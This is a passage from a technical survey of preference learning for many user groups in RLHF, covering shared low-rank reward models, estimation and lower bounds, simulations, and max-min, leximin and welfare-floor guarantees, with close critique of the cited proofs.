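Here $U$ is a $d \times r$ matrix with orthonormal columns, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. Its columns are directions in feature space shared by all groups, and the $r$ coefficients in $w_m$ describe how much group $m$ cares about each direction.

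Groups can share directions even when they disagree. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, group 2's rewards are the negative of group 1's, up to a constant. Both groups can therefore use a single direction with coefficients of opposite sign, and each group's comparisons help estimate that direction for the other.

Separate estimation has $Md$ unknowns. The shared model has $r(d + M - r)$: $dr$ for the directions and $Mr$ for the coefficients, minus $r^2$ because different choices of $U$ and $w_m$ can give identical rewards. With $d = 1{,}000$, $r = 5$ and $M = 200$, this reduces 200,000 unknowns to 5,975. Rotating the columns of $U$ and adjusting the coefficients to match changes no reward, so the data determine only the space that the columns span, and an analyst can't read a single column as "brevity" or "politeness".

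The learner estimates everything together by minimizing

$$\ell(U, w_1,\dots,w_M) = -\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(y_{m,i}\; w_m^\top U^\top x_{m,i}\big).$$

Each group keeps its own coefficients, unlike when the comparisons are pooled to fit one reward. The formula is no longer convex because it multiplies $U$ by the coefficients, and both are unknown. The theorem below concerns the global minimum. In the simulation, Zhong and colleagues alternate between updating $U$ and updating the coefficients, from three starting points, and this search can fail to reach that minimum.

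### The bound for the shared model

The theorem assumes that the groups are diverse. Let $G$ be the average of $w_m w_m^\top$ over the groups. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\nu$, must be positive, and its largest must be at most $\kappa\nu$ for a constant $\kappa$. So the groups together must use all $r$ directions to a comparable degree, although two groups may still have identical preferences.

The second condition is that the feature differences, under the distribution that generates the comparisons, have a variance between two positive constants in all $d$ directions. The theorem also assumes that this distribution is the same for every group, so it does not cover a dataset in which doctors compare medical answers and lawyers compare legal ones.

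If, in addition, $n$ is much larger than $d + \log(M/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimates for all groups satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta_m - \theta_m\|_{\Sigma_m} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where $\Sigma_m$ is the covariance matrix of group $m$'s comparisons and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor that does not depend on $n$, $d$, $r$ or $M$.

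The middle term comes from estimating the shared directions, and it shrinks as $M$ grows because every group's comparisons help estimate them. The $r^2$ term comes from estimating each group's coefficients. It does not shrink as $M$ grows, because other groups' answers do not reveal how much group $m$ cares about each direction. The logarithm comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for all groups at once.

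A group has only $r$ coefficients, so a cost of $r^2$ is surprising. The proof explains where the extra factor comes from. It begins with the squared prediction error summed over all groups. The true and estimated weights each form a matrix of rank $r$, so their difference has rank at most $2r$, and only noise within some $2r$-dimensional subspace can affect the estimate. For a subspace chosen in advance, that noise contributes about $Mr$. The actual subspace depends on the data, so the proof covers all possible subspaces with a fine grid and requires the noise to be small at every grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about $rd\log d$, which gives

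$$n\sum_{m=1}^M \|\hat\theta_m - \theta_m\|^2_{\Sigma_m} \;\lesssim\; Mr + rd\log d + \log(1/\delta).$$

Dividing by $Mn$ gives an average squared error of order $(r + rd\log d/M)/n$. A few groups could still have large errors, so the proof next bounds the distance between the estimated and true shared subspaces. The Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far errors in a matrix can tilt its main directions, makes this distance small if even the weakest shared direction is strong. A direction's strength is the sum of the groups' squared coefficients on it. The total strength is of order $M$, and diversity guarantees each of the $r$ directions about $M/r$ of it. The squared subspace error is then at most about $r/M$ times the squared error summed over groups, or $(r^2 + dr^2\log d/M)/n$.

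Finally, once the subspace is estimated, each group has only $r$ coefficients left to fit. The single-group argument bounds their squared error by $(r + \log(M/\delta))/n$ plus the subspace error, and adding these terms gives the theorem. The second factor of $r$ comes from turning a bound on the average across groups into a bound for every group. This factor also causes the $\sqrt r$ gap between the theorem's bound and the known lower bound.

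### How many groups make sharing worthwhile

The table compares the guarantees for $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 5$. Dividing an entry by $n$ gives a squared error, up to constants and the logarithmic term in $\delta$. The last column is a simple count of unknowns per group, the value one would expect from an ideal analysis.

| Groups $M$ | Separate estimation | Joint, bound for every group | Joint, bound on the average | Unknowns per group in the shared model |
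|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 8,660 | 1,732 | 254 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,752 | 350 | 55 |
| 178 | 1,000 | 995 | 199 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 198 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 8 | 5.5 |

The bound for every group improves on separate estimation only when the number of groups $M$ exceeds about $r^2\log d$, which is 173 here, or 178 once we include the $r^2$ term. The bound on the average needs at least 35 groups, so neither bound improves on separate estimation for a developer who divides users into 20 groups.

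Joint estimation wouldn't necessarily do worse than separate estimation with 20 groups. An intermediate step in the same proof bounds the joint estimate's average squared error by about $d/n$ for any number of groups, which matches separate estimation up to constants. The number of unknowns suggests a large gain even at $M = 20$, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

A more serious limitation is that every group must supply many more than $d$ comparisons. At $n = 10{,}000$, the separate bound is about 0.32 and the joint bound with 1,000 groups is about 0.14, again leaving out constants. This improvement is useful, but it applies to groups that could have estimated their rewards reasonably well alone. The theorem does not cover a group with 50 comparisons, which would have the most to gain. The requirement is even harder to meet with large models. The last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama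 3 has 4,096 features, so each group would need tens of thousands of comparisons.

The proof uses this requirement twice, first to ensure that each group's covariance matrix is close to the common one in all $d$ directions, and then to control an error that arises because the learner estimates the subspace from the same answers it uses to fit the coefficients. Fitting the subspace on one part of the data and the coefficients on another would remove the second need for the requirement, but not the first.

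### A simulation with 24 groups

Zhong and colleagues test joint estimation on simulated data with 24 groups, $d = 24$ and $r = 3$. Three equally likely prompts have nine possible responses each, which makes $9^3 = 729$ deterministic policies, few enough to check every one. The groups form three clusters of eight. Groups in the same cluster care about the same single direction and differ only in how strongly, by at most 5% from the cluster's average. The other 21 features have no effect on any reward, but the estimation doesn't use this fact. Every comparison is between one of the first eight responses and the ninth. Half of the groups in each cluster supply $n$ comparisons and the other half $2n$, with $n$ between 150 and 3,000. Zhong and colleagues repeat each setting 100 times.

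Joint estimation had the lower error throughout. At $n = 150$, the root-mean-square error across groups was 0.399 for joint estimation and 0.622 for separate estimation. At $n = 3{,}000$, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225.

The main theorem does not predict this gain. Without constants and the term in $\delta$, its bound has $9 + 28.6 = 37.6$ where separate estimation has 24. Read as a prediction, this would make the joint error 25% larger. The bound on the average does better:

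| Basis for the prediction | Joint error as a share of separate error |
|---|---|
| Bound for every group | 1.25 |
| Bound on the average | 0.72 |
| Count of unknowns | 0.48 |
| Observed at $n = 150$ | 0.64 |
| Observed at $n = 3{,}000$ | 0.53 |

With the most data, the count of unknowns comes closest. This supports the suspicion that the theorem's threshold for $M$ is high more because of how the theorem is proved than because the problem requires it.

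Neither error fell as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. At that rate, twenty times as many comparisons would have divided both errors by 4.5, but the joint error fell by a factor of 3.4 and the separate error by a factor of 2.8. A likely reason is that both methods restrict the weights to a length of at most 1.06, and the true lengths are close to 1. With few comparisons, that restriction prevents the largest errors.

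The simulation's setup favors the shared model, because the learner knows that $r = 3$, the clusters use the three directions equally, and even the smallest groups have six times as many comparisons as features. Joint estimation also led to policies with lower Nash suboptimality at every sample size. But only the joint method chose its policies pessimistically, so the errors in the weights are cleaner evidence that sharing helps.

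Zhong and colleagues include two more baselines that discard the labels and fit a single reward, one weighting all comparisons equally and the other weighting all groups equally. Both leave a gap in Nash welfare that doesn't shrink with more data. The simulation's rewards imply that, with unlimited data, the pooled reward ranks a compromise response first at every prompt, which gives the three clusters average rewards of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50. The best policy gives each cluster its favorite response at one of the three prompts, which raises the first cluster's average to 0.83 and the third's to 0.58 without lowering the second's.

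This difference looks tiny in Nash welfare (9.17 against 9.22) because Zhong and colleagues add a constant of 8.5 to every reward. The two pooled baselines also can't differ much, because half of each cluster supplies twice as much data as the other half, so every cluster accounts for a third of the comparisons under either weighting. The design therefore doesn't test the more worrying case, in which everyone who shares a preference supplies little data.

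### A direction that only one group uses

Diversity can fail even when groups differ sharply. Suppose 99 groups care only about brevity, and one group, made up of people who use screen readers, cares only about layout. There are two shared directions, and every $w_m$ has length 1. The eigenvalues of $G$ are 0.99 and 0.01, so $\kappa$ is 99. With 50 groups for each direction, both eigenvalues would be 0.5. For the same summed error in the weights, the bound on the squared subspace error from the Davis–Kahan step is 4,950 times larger with the 99-to-1 split than with the even split.

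Only the hundredth group's answers provide information about layout, so the learner must estimate that group's direction in $d$ dimensions from those answers alone, with an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, as in separate estimation. Recruiting another thousand groups that care about brevity wouldn't help. If this screen-reader group is also the worst off, max-min welfare depends entirely on the least accurately estimated reward.

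Joint estimation can even do harm here if the analyst chooses $r$ too small. The theorem assumes $r$ is known, but in practice the analyst has to choose it, perhaps by checking how much of the variation between groups each direction explains. Brevity explains 99% of that variation, which could lead the analyst to choose $r = 1$. The model then can't represent a preference for layout, so the error for the hundredth group persists however much data that group supplies. Separate estimation would eventually estimate that group's reward accurately.

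### Richer features, new users and adapted models

The shared directions above are linear combinations of known features. Park and colleagues allow a general function $\psi$, such as a neural network, to turn the $d$ features into $r$ new ones, so that $R_m(s,a) = w_m^\top\psi(\phi(s,a))$. They estimate $\psi$ and the coefficients jointly and then choose a separate pessimistic policy for each person or group. Its value to that group falls short of a target policy's by at most, up to constants,

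$$C_m\sqrt{\frac{r\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{Mn} + \frac{r + \log(M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is a coverage coefficient for group $m$. The bracketing number $\mathcal N$ measures the richness of the model by counting the pairs of lower and upper limits needed to enclose every pattern of choice probabilities the model can produce, to an accuracy of $1/(Mn)$. For linear maps, $\log\mathcal N$ is about $r(d+M)$, apart from logarithms. The expression under the root then becomes $(r^2 + dr^2/M)/n$, in agreement with Zhong and colleagues.

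The hidden constants are larger, however. By the paper's definitions, the first term includes a factor of $(2 + e^{2R} + e^{-2R})^4$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. At $R = 1$, this factor is already about 8,200.

Besides diversity, Park and colleagues assume that the representation is essentially unique, which means that if two functions $\psi$ and $\psi'$ lead to nearly the same rewards on average, for diverse coefficients, they must nearly agree on every possible response, up to a rotation. Park and colleagues prove this for linear maps with sufficiently varied features. The assumption is strong for neural networks, because two networks can agree on typical text and differ on unusual text, which a policy trained to maximize reward may well produce.

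Their second theorem concerns a new user who arrives after the learner has estimated $\psi$. The learner keeps $\psi$ fixed and fits only the user's $r$ coefficients. The bound has the same form, with $\log(1/\delta)$ in place of $\log(M/\delta)$. It holds only if the new user's reward is a weighting of the features already learned. If the first screen-reader user arrives after the learner has trained on 99 groups that care about brevity, the learned feature is useless for estimating that user's reward.

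This theorem also assumes a condition on covariance matrices that, for linear maps, takes about $d$ comparisons to satisfy. A new user should need far fewer, because the estimate of $\psi$ is fixed before the new answers come in. Only the covariance of about $2r$ features then has to be accurate, which takes on the order of $r$ comparisons. A proof along these lines would give a guarantee for people who answer few questions, as long as earlier groups have answered many. The 24-group theorem gives no such guarantee. SharedRep-RLHF, a method aimed at minority groups, also builds on shared features.

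These models still give no estimate for someone who has made no comparisons. Lee, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use information about the users. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, they replace predefined groups with user contexts, assume low-rank interactions between these contexts and the features of prompts and responses, and study distribution shifts. For example, let $c$ be a list of a user's known characteristics and consider a reward of the form $c^\top\Theta\,\phi(s,a)$, where $\Theta$ is a low-rank matrix. Once the learner has estimated $\Theta$, it can predict a user's preferences from $c$ alone. The drawback of this form is that two people with the same recorded characteristics always get the same reward function.

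*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brings the shared structure closer to how developers train language models by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps a model's original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In the paper's method, all users share the first thin matrix and each user has a separate second one.

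Sharing saves less here than in the linear model, where it reduces $d$ unknowns per user to little more than $r$. For a square weight matrix, sharing one of the thin matrices in LoRA can at best halve the number of unknowns per user. If the weight matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the adaptation has rank 16, ordinary LoRA has 131,072 unknowns per user. Sharing leaves 65,536 for each user, plus another 65,536 that all users share.

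The more useful contribution is a bound for the case where the low-rank assumption is only approximately true. Let $T$ be the variation between users that the best rank-$r$ approximation leaves out, summed over all users, and let $b_m$ be the part that belongs to user $m$. Even with unlimited data, the bound on user $m$'s loss retains a term proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{T}{M}} + b_m}.$$

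In the screen-reader example with $r = 1$, $T$ is 1, and $b_m$ is 1 for the hundredth group and 0 for the rest. The expression comes to about 0.32 for each brevity group and 1.05 for the screen-reader group. Liu and colleagues also bound the average loss across users, but that bound does not include $b_m$. In the example, only the 0.32 remains, so a developer who looked at the average would not notice that the method fails one group completely.

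They say that the required number of comparisons per user grows as $1/\varepsilon$, but the square root in their bound implies $1/\varepsilon^2$. They also treat $\nu$ as a constant in that calculation, but it is at most of order $1/r$ because the $r$ directions share a fixed total. Including $\nu$ brings back the extra factor of $r$ found in the linear theorem.

Another problem is that their theorem on recovering the shared matrix assumes only that rewards do not change too quickly with the parameters. A reward function that ignores its parameters meets this assumption, but no data could then identify the shared matrix. The theorem also needs something like the feature condition of Zhong and colleagues.

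Liu and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With Llama 3 8B, it predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. They used comparisons from the five labelers who had made the most, so these gains of about one percentage point were measured on people with plenty of data of their own.

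## How many comparisons are unavoidable

An upper bound shows how many comparisons are enough for one particular method. A better method, or a sharper proof, might get by with fewer. A minimax lower bound limits how much improvement is possible. It has the form

$$\inf_{\hat\pi}\;\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{SubOpt}_Q(\hat\pi)\big]\;\ge\;\text{some positive number},$$

where $Q$ ranges over a family of problems and $\hat\pi$ over every possible way of turning a dataset into a policy. Whatever method the learner uses, at least one problem in the family makes its expected suboptimality that large. Other problems in the family may be easy. If everyone strongly prefers the same response, a few dozen comparisons can be enough.

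### One doubtful response

The proof needs two problems that are hard to distinguish from the data but have different best policies. Suppose a prompt has responses A and B and a reference response O. The learner knows B's reward. A's reward is either $\Delta$ above B's or $\Delta$ below it, and the dataset holds $k$ comparisons of A with O. Choosing the wrong response lowers the reward by $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is large, a few comparisons are enough to identify the better response, and if it is tiny, a mistake barely lowers the reward, so the problem is hardest for values of $\Delta$ in between.

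The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses. In this case, it is at most $k\Delta^2/2$ for $k$ comparisons. When $\Delta = 1/\sqrt k$, it is at most 1/2, and standard inequalities imply that any method chooses wrongly at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two problems. The expected loss is therefore at least $1/(4\sqrt k)$, or 0.025 for 100 comparisons.

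To bring in the number of features, Zhu and colleagues repeat this dilemma at many prompts. Park and colleagues spell out the construction with $r$ features and $r/3$ equally likely prompts. Each prompt has its own features, so answers about one prompt say nothing about another. The coverage coefficient enters because comparisons of A are rare. For a policy that always answers A, the coefficient is 1 divided by the square root of A's share of the data at each prompt. If that share is $2/C^2$, the coefficient is $C/\sqrt2$, within an allowed limit of $C$. Each doubtful response then gets $k = 6n/(rC^2)$ comparisons, and the expected loss is at least

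$$\frac14\,C\sqrt{\frac{r}{6n}} \;\approx\; 0.1\,C\sqrt{\frac rn}.$$

The shares here correct a slip by Park and colleagues, who print them as $1-2C^2$ for A and $2C^2$ for B. Those values cannot be probabilities when $C \ge 2$. Replacing $C^2$ with $1/C^2$ would not be enough, because A would then be the common response and the result would lose the factor $C$.

For one group with $d$ features, the same argument gives a loss of order $C\sqrt{d/n}$. This matches the upper bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for a pessimistic policy, up to constants and a term in $\delta$.

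### From one group to several

Zhong and colleagues extend the result to $M$ groups with $n$ comparisons each. They assume that $r > 6$, that $C \ge 2$ and that $n$ is at least a constant times $rC^2$. For some feature map, every method then has a suboptimality of at least

$$c\,C\sqrt{\frac rn}$$

on some problem whose coverage coefficient is at most $C$. The constant $c$ is unspecified. Park and colleagues prove the same rate under the same conditions for their log-sum-exp family, for every real $\alpha$.

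Both proofs reuse the one-group problems. Zhong and colleagues make all $M$ groups identical and give them a single shared dataset, so the learner sees $n$ distinct comparisons instead of $Mn$. Every group then gets the same value, so average welfare equals that value and the one-group bound applies. The proof by Park and colleagues requires the best policy overall to also be best for each person, which in these problems means everyone has the same weights.

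Identical groups violate the diversity condition behind the upper bounds, because their weights all point in the same direction. The lower bound therefore covers a wider family of problems than the upper bounds do, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Sharing one dataset across groups is a bigger problem, because real groups answer separately. If $M$ identical groups answer independently, the learner can pool $Mn$ comparisons of the same rewards, so the one-group argument gives a lower bound of only $C\sqrt{r/(Mn)}$.

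With independent answers and many groups, $cC\sqrt{r/n}$ is not a valid lower bound for utilitarian welfare, because only the average of the groups' weights matters and independent errors partly cancel in an average. Suppose each of 100 groups is nearly indifferent between A and B and supplies 400 comparisons of them. The standard error of one group's reward gap is 0.1, but the standard error of the average gap is 0.01. If the learner knows the $r$ shared directions, averaging the groups' estimates gives an error of order $\sqrt{r/(Mn)}$, plus a bias of order $r/n$ because the logistic curve is not a straight line. For $r = 9$, $n = 3{,}600$ and $M = 100$, these terms are 0.005 and 0.0025, while $\sqrt{r/n}$ is 0.05.

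It does hold for max-min welfare. Suppose one group faces the doubtful responses above and all the others are well off whatever the policy does. Welfare then equals the value to that group, and the other groups' answers do not help the learner choose between A and B. The other groups' weights can be as diverse as the upper bound requires.

### What separates the bounds

For the pessimistic policy of Zhong and colleagues, the upper bound on suboptimality is the joint estimation error times the coverage coefficient. Under the square root, that error contains $r^2 + dr^2\log d/M + \log(M/\delta)$, while the lower bound contains only $r$. So even with very many groups, the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt r$ in the error, or a factor of $r$ in the number of comparisons.

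Zhong and colleagues relate this factor to an open problem in 2020 work by Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan on regression tasks that share a few linear directions. Park and colleagues point to the same gap in that work and leave it to future research. The difficulty does not come from the Bradley–Terry model, since in regression the learner observes noisy numbers rather than choices between responses.

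Large-sample theory suggests that the upper bound is the loose one. Suppose all groups compare responses drawn from the same distribution, with similar curvature, and let $n$ grow while $d$, $r$ and $M$ stay fixed. The squared error for group $m$ then approaches a constant times

$$\frac{r + (d-r)\,\ell_m}{n}, \qquad \ell_m = w_m^\top\Big(\sum_{j=1}^M w_j w_j^\top\Big)^{-1} w_m.$$

The leverage $\ell_m$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the shared directions depend on group $m$ alone. The leverages add up to $r$, so if they are equal, each is $r/M$, and the numerator is exactly the number of unknowns per group in the shared model, with no $r^2$. The screen-reader group from the earlier example has a leverage of 1, so its numerator is $d$, the same as in separate estimation. There is still no proof that the formula is accurate at realistic values of $n$.

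The gap of $\sqrt r$ remains for neural networks as well as for linear features. Park and colleagues say that their method is near-optimal for general feature functions because the richness term $\log\mathcal N$ in their upper bound can be small. But every group has $r$ free coefficients, so $\log\mathcal N$ would be of order $Mr$ or more even if the learner knew the feature function. The first term of their bound then contributes at least $r^2/n$, which is enough to leave the gap in place.

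The lower bound has no counterpart to the term $dr^2\log d/M$, although learning the directions unavoidably requires some data. When $M = r$, the weight vectors always lie in some $r$-dimensional space, so the shared structure adds no constraint, and a worst-off group needs as much data as it would alone. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 7$, the lower bound understates that requirement by a factor of about 140. The leverage formula suggests that the true term is closer to $dr/M$.

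Some of the logarithms are necessary too. In the example with one doubtful response, bringing the chance of a wrong choice below $\delta$ takes at least $2\log(1/4\delta)/\Delta^2$ comparisons. Estimating every group's weights accurately at once requires a term in $\log M$, but learning a good policy may not require such estimates. The $\log d$ comes from the grid of subspaces in the proof and may be avoidable.

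### Numbers for one target

For $r = 5$, $C = 2$ and a target suboptimality of 0.1, the lower bound with $c = 1$ is $C^2r/0.1^2 = 2{,}000$ comparisons per group. The theorem does not cover $r = 5$, however; at $r = 7$, the smallest value it allows, the bound is 2,800. The other rows of the table use $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ and also set all constants to 1.

| Basis for the number of comparisons per group | 200 groups | 10,000 groups |
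|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Large-sample formula, equal leverages | 12,000 | 2,200 |
| Upper bound, $r^2$ term only | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Upper bound, all terms | 359,000 | 21,800 |
| Separate estimation | 403,000 | 405,000 |

These figures omit constant factors, so they are unsuitable for deciding how many comparisons to collect. The construction above proves the lower bound with a constant of about 0.1. The number of comparisons scales with the square of that constant, which reduces 2,000 to about 21. The upper bound for a single group includes the factor $1/\gamma^2$, which is about 91 even if no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, and this raises the 10,000 in the third row to 910,000.

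The target may also be too large for the argument to apply. Park and colleagues keep rewards small by requiring $\Delta < 1/(6r)$. With $r = 9$, a wrong choice between A and B then loses less than 0.02, so those problems cannot show that a target of 0.1 requires any comparisons. The argument applies to that target only if the family of problems allows larger rewards. A simulation with rewards fitted to a pilot dataset would be a better basis for planning.

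### Whether many groups are harder than one

In the March 2024 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues report a separation between learning for many groups and learning for one. The lower bound in that version is $CM\sqrt{r/n}$, which is $M$ times the bound in the current version.

For utilitarian welfare, that factor arises only because the March version adds up the groups' values instead of averaging them. With 20 groups, a loss of 0.1 in the sum is a loss of 0.005 per group, which takes 400 times as many comparisons to reach as a loss of 0.1 per group. Dividing by $M$ removes the factor and leaves $C\sqrt{r/n}$. This is smaller than the one-group bound of $C\sqrt{d/n}$ whenever $r$ is below $d$, so it cannot show that many groups are harder than one group with unrestricted weights.

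When Nash welfare is written as a product, even the factor $M$ depends on the size of the gains. With ten groups, a small error in one group's gain changes the product by about 0.002 times that error if each group gains 1/2, and by 512 times that error if each gains 2.

Zhong and colleagues also attribute the separation to a larger coverage coefficient. For Nash and max-min welfare, the March version also needs data on each group's least-liked response. In the construction above, a response that appears in a quarter of the comparisons has a coefficient of 2. One that appears in a thousandth of them has a coefficient of 32 and needs 250 times as much data for the same bound. This requirement comes from the choice of zero point and does not apply to utilitarian welfare.

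Another part of the coverage problem does come from having several groups. The coefficient is the maximum over all groups, so every group's data must cover the policy chosen for everyone. If each group mostly compared responses it likes, a compromise may be rare in all the datasets. A compromise that appears in 1% of a group's comparisons has a coefficient of 10, even if the group's favorite has a coefficient of 2.

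The welfare functions differ most clearly in the total number of comparisons they require. Under utilitarian welfare, averaging makes the total for $M$ groups about the same as for one group with the same features, provided each group supplies enough data to keep the bias small. Under max-min welfare, any group could be the worst off. Even if the learner knows the shared directions, when one group has supplied far fewer than $rC^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, the learner misses the target $\varepsilon$ on some problem where that group determines welfare. A guarantee for all such problems therefore needs that many comparisons from every group, so the total is $M$ times what one group would need.

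## Guarantees for the worst-off group: max-min, leximin and welfare floors

The abstract of the March 2024 paper by Zhong and colleagues announces a bound for leximin welfare, but the corresponding theorem concerns only the worst-off group. It bounds a policy's loss in

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\min_m \big(R_m(s,\pi(s)) - \min_a R_m(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

and an appendix explains that leximin is reduced to a minimum for simplicity. The current version of the paper calls its target egalitarian welfare, which is the more accurate name. The March formula also takes the minimum at each prompt before averaging, just as that version does with the product for Nash welfare.

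### What leximin adds

A max-min learner with unlimited data could return a policy that gives three groups (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) even if another policy gives them (0.3, 0.9, 0.9), which is better for two groups and worse for none. No policy can improve on a leximin-best policy for one group without making another group worse off. If policies can be randomized, each group also gets the same value under every leximin-best policy. For example, two policies that give (0.3, 0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.4) tie under leximin, but a coin flip between them gives (0.3, 0.65, 0.65), which leximin ranks above both.

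This extra protection is hard to guarantee from data. Suppose response A gives three groups (0.50, 0.50, 0.95) and response B gives them (0.51, 0.52, 0.53). Max-min and leximin both select B. If the learner underestimates group 1's value under B by slightly more than 0.01, both select A instead. This mistake lowers the minimum by 0.01 and raises group 3's value by 0.42.

Here the error raises group 3's value. If A had the slightly higher minimum, the same kind of error would lower that value by 0.42. A policy can therefore be nearly optimal for the worst-off group while the other groups' values are far from their leximin values.

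Detecting a reward gap of 0.01 takes many comparisons. If group 1's true gap between A and B is 0.01, an estimate from 40,000 of the group's comparisons has a standard error of about 0.01, so it has the wrong sign about 16% of the time.

No number of comparisons can guarantee, for every problem, that all groups end up close to their leximin values, because the gap could always be smaller. Let group 1's value be 0.50 under A and either $0.50+\Delta$ or $0.50-\Delta$ under B, and leave the other values as they are. For $\Delta$ below 0.02, leximin selects B in the first case and A in the second, even when it can choose a random mixture. Suppose group 1 supplies $k > 2{,}500$ comparisons of A and B, and set $\Delta = 1/\sqrt k$. By the two-hypothesis argument behind the lower bounds, any method favors the wrong response at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two cases. When it does,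 the loss in the minimum is at most $1/\sqrt k$, which vanishes as $k$ grows, but group 3's value is at least 0.21 away from its leximin value for every such $k$.

### Approximate leximin in supervised learning

The same instability arises without comparisons. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) study models that predict known labels, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Their goal is to minimize the highest group error, then the second highest, and so on, and they believe they are the first to study this goal when the errors have to be estimated.

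Their example has three groups and two classifiers. The first has error rates (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second has $(0.5+2\alpha,\, 0,\, 0.5)$ for a tiny $\alpha$. Only the first classifier achieves the lowest possible maximum, 0.5, so it is the leximin solution. But if the learner slightly overestimates that maximum and allows errors up to $0.5+\alpha$, an even mixture of the classifiers is also allowed, with errors $(0.5+\alpha,\, 0.25,\, 0.25)$. The learner prefers this mixture because it lowers the second-highest error from 0.5 to 0.25, even though group 3's error rises from 0 to 0.25.

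This rules out the most natural definition of approximate leximin, which requires each sorted error to be within $\alpha$ of its leximin value. If the second classifier's error for group 1 happens to be 0.5 in the sample, the leximin errors in the sample are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), while those in the population are still (0.5, 0.5, 0). No mixture of the two classifiers then satisfies the definition in both the sample and the population.

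Diana and colleagues therefore allow some slack at each stage. A model satisfies their definition if, for some choice of slacks no larger than $\alpha$, it is nearly the best at every stage among the models that passed the earlier stages. In the example, both the first classifier and the even mixture satisfy the definition.

They also replace the $j$-th highest error with the sum of the $j$ highest errors, for computational reasons. If two models have errors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), each has a second-highest error of 0, but their even mixture has a second-highest error of 0.25. Two models can therefore satisfy a limit on the second-highest error while their mixture violates it, which makes the set of acceptable models non-convex and hard to search. Limits on sums of the highest errors don't have this problem. The two versions select the same models when there is no slack, but how they are related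 with slack is an open question.

For group values, the convex version first maximizes the lowest value, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest. In the earlier example, these values are 0.50, 1.00 and 1.95 for A, and 0.51, 1.03 and 1.56 for B.

With 20 groups there are over a million subsets of groups, each with its own limit, but the algorithm never lists them. It treats the problem as a game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor sorts the group errors, finds the subset that exceeds its limit by the most and puts weight on those groups. The learner then reduces the weighted error. For regression models, the number of rounds in the proof grows as $1/\alpha^4$, so halving the tolerance $\alpha$ multiplies the number of rounds by about 16.

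### What the generalization bound guarantees

The generalization theorem starts from a condition that must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$: for every model and every group, the error in the sample is within $\beta$ of the error in the population. If a model then satisfies the convex definition on the sample for the $\ell$ highest errors, with tolerance $\alpha$, it also satisfies the definition on the population with tolerance

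$$\alpha' = \alpha + 2\ell\beta.$$

For three groups and $\beta = 0.01$, the tolerance grows by 0.06.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the definition is very lenient. The slack can differ between models, and the definition does not rule out negative values. Suppose model G has errors (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and model H has errors (0.5, 0.4, 0.4). H is worse for two groups and better for none. But if we give H a slack of $\alpha$ and G a slack of $-\alpha$, G fails the first stage. H is then the only model left, so it passes every later stage. By the same argument, any model whose highest error is within $\alpha$ of the lowest possible maximum satisfies the definition.

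Requiring nonnegative slack would exclude H but make the theorem false. If G's sample error for group 1 were 0.51, H would be the exact leximin solution in the sample, with no slack, but would still be far from acceptable in the population. The proof relies on slacks that can be negative. The theorem therefore guarantees little more than max-min does, although the algorithm is designed to reduce the other groups' errors too.

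A more limited guarantee is possible for the two lowest group values. Suppose every estimated group value is within $\beta$ of the truth for every policy. The learner keeps all policies whose estimated minimum is within $2\beta$ of the highest estimated minimum, and from these chooses the one with the highest estimated sum of the two lowest values. The learner always keeps the true leximin policy, so the chosen policy's lowest and second-lowest values are each at most $4\beta$ below those of the leximin policy. The argument fails at the third level because the learner may discard the leximin policy at the second level, as in the example with two classifiers.

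Diana and colleagues' results all concern prediction losses. An error rate has a natural zero, and the learner can measure it directly on labeled data. With comparisons, the learner has to infer group values from a model of people's choices and make a further assumption to fix their levels. The uniform condition is also harder to meet, since it requires accurate value estimates for every policy, including those that use responses the dataset barely covers.

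No leximin theorem for preference data appears to have been published. The closest result may be in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026). Its method learns a policy that can respond differently to different groups, so that within each group, no feasible fixed distribution over responses is substantially preferred to it on average. This is stronger than a guarantee for the worst-off group alone. But if each group can have its own response, much of the conflict that leximin is meant to resolve disappears. A developer cannot use the result to choose between two responses when everyone must get the same one.

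### A floor for a protected group

A developer can instead require that a particular group's value not fall below a fixed level. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, analyze this target for a main population, group 1, and a protected group, group 2. Both groups compare the same $N$ pairs of responses, and the learner estimates a linear reward for each. It then aims to solve

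$$\max_\pi\; V_1(\pi) - \eta\,D(\pi,\pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_2(\pi) \ge F.$$

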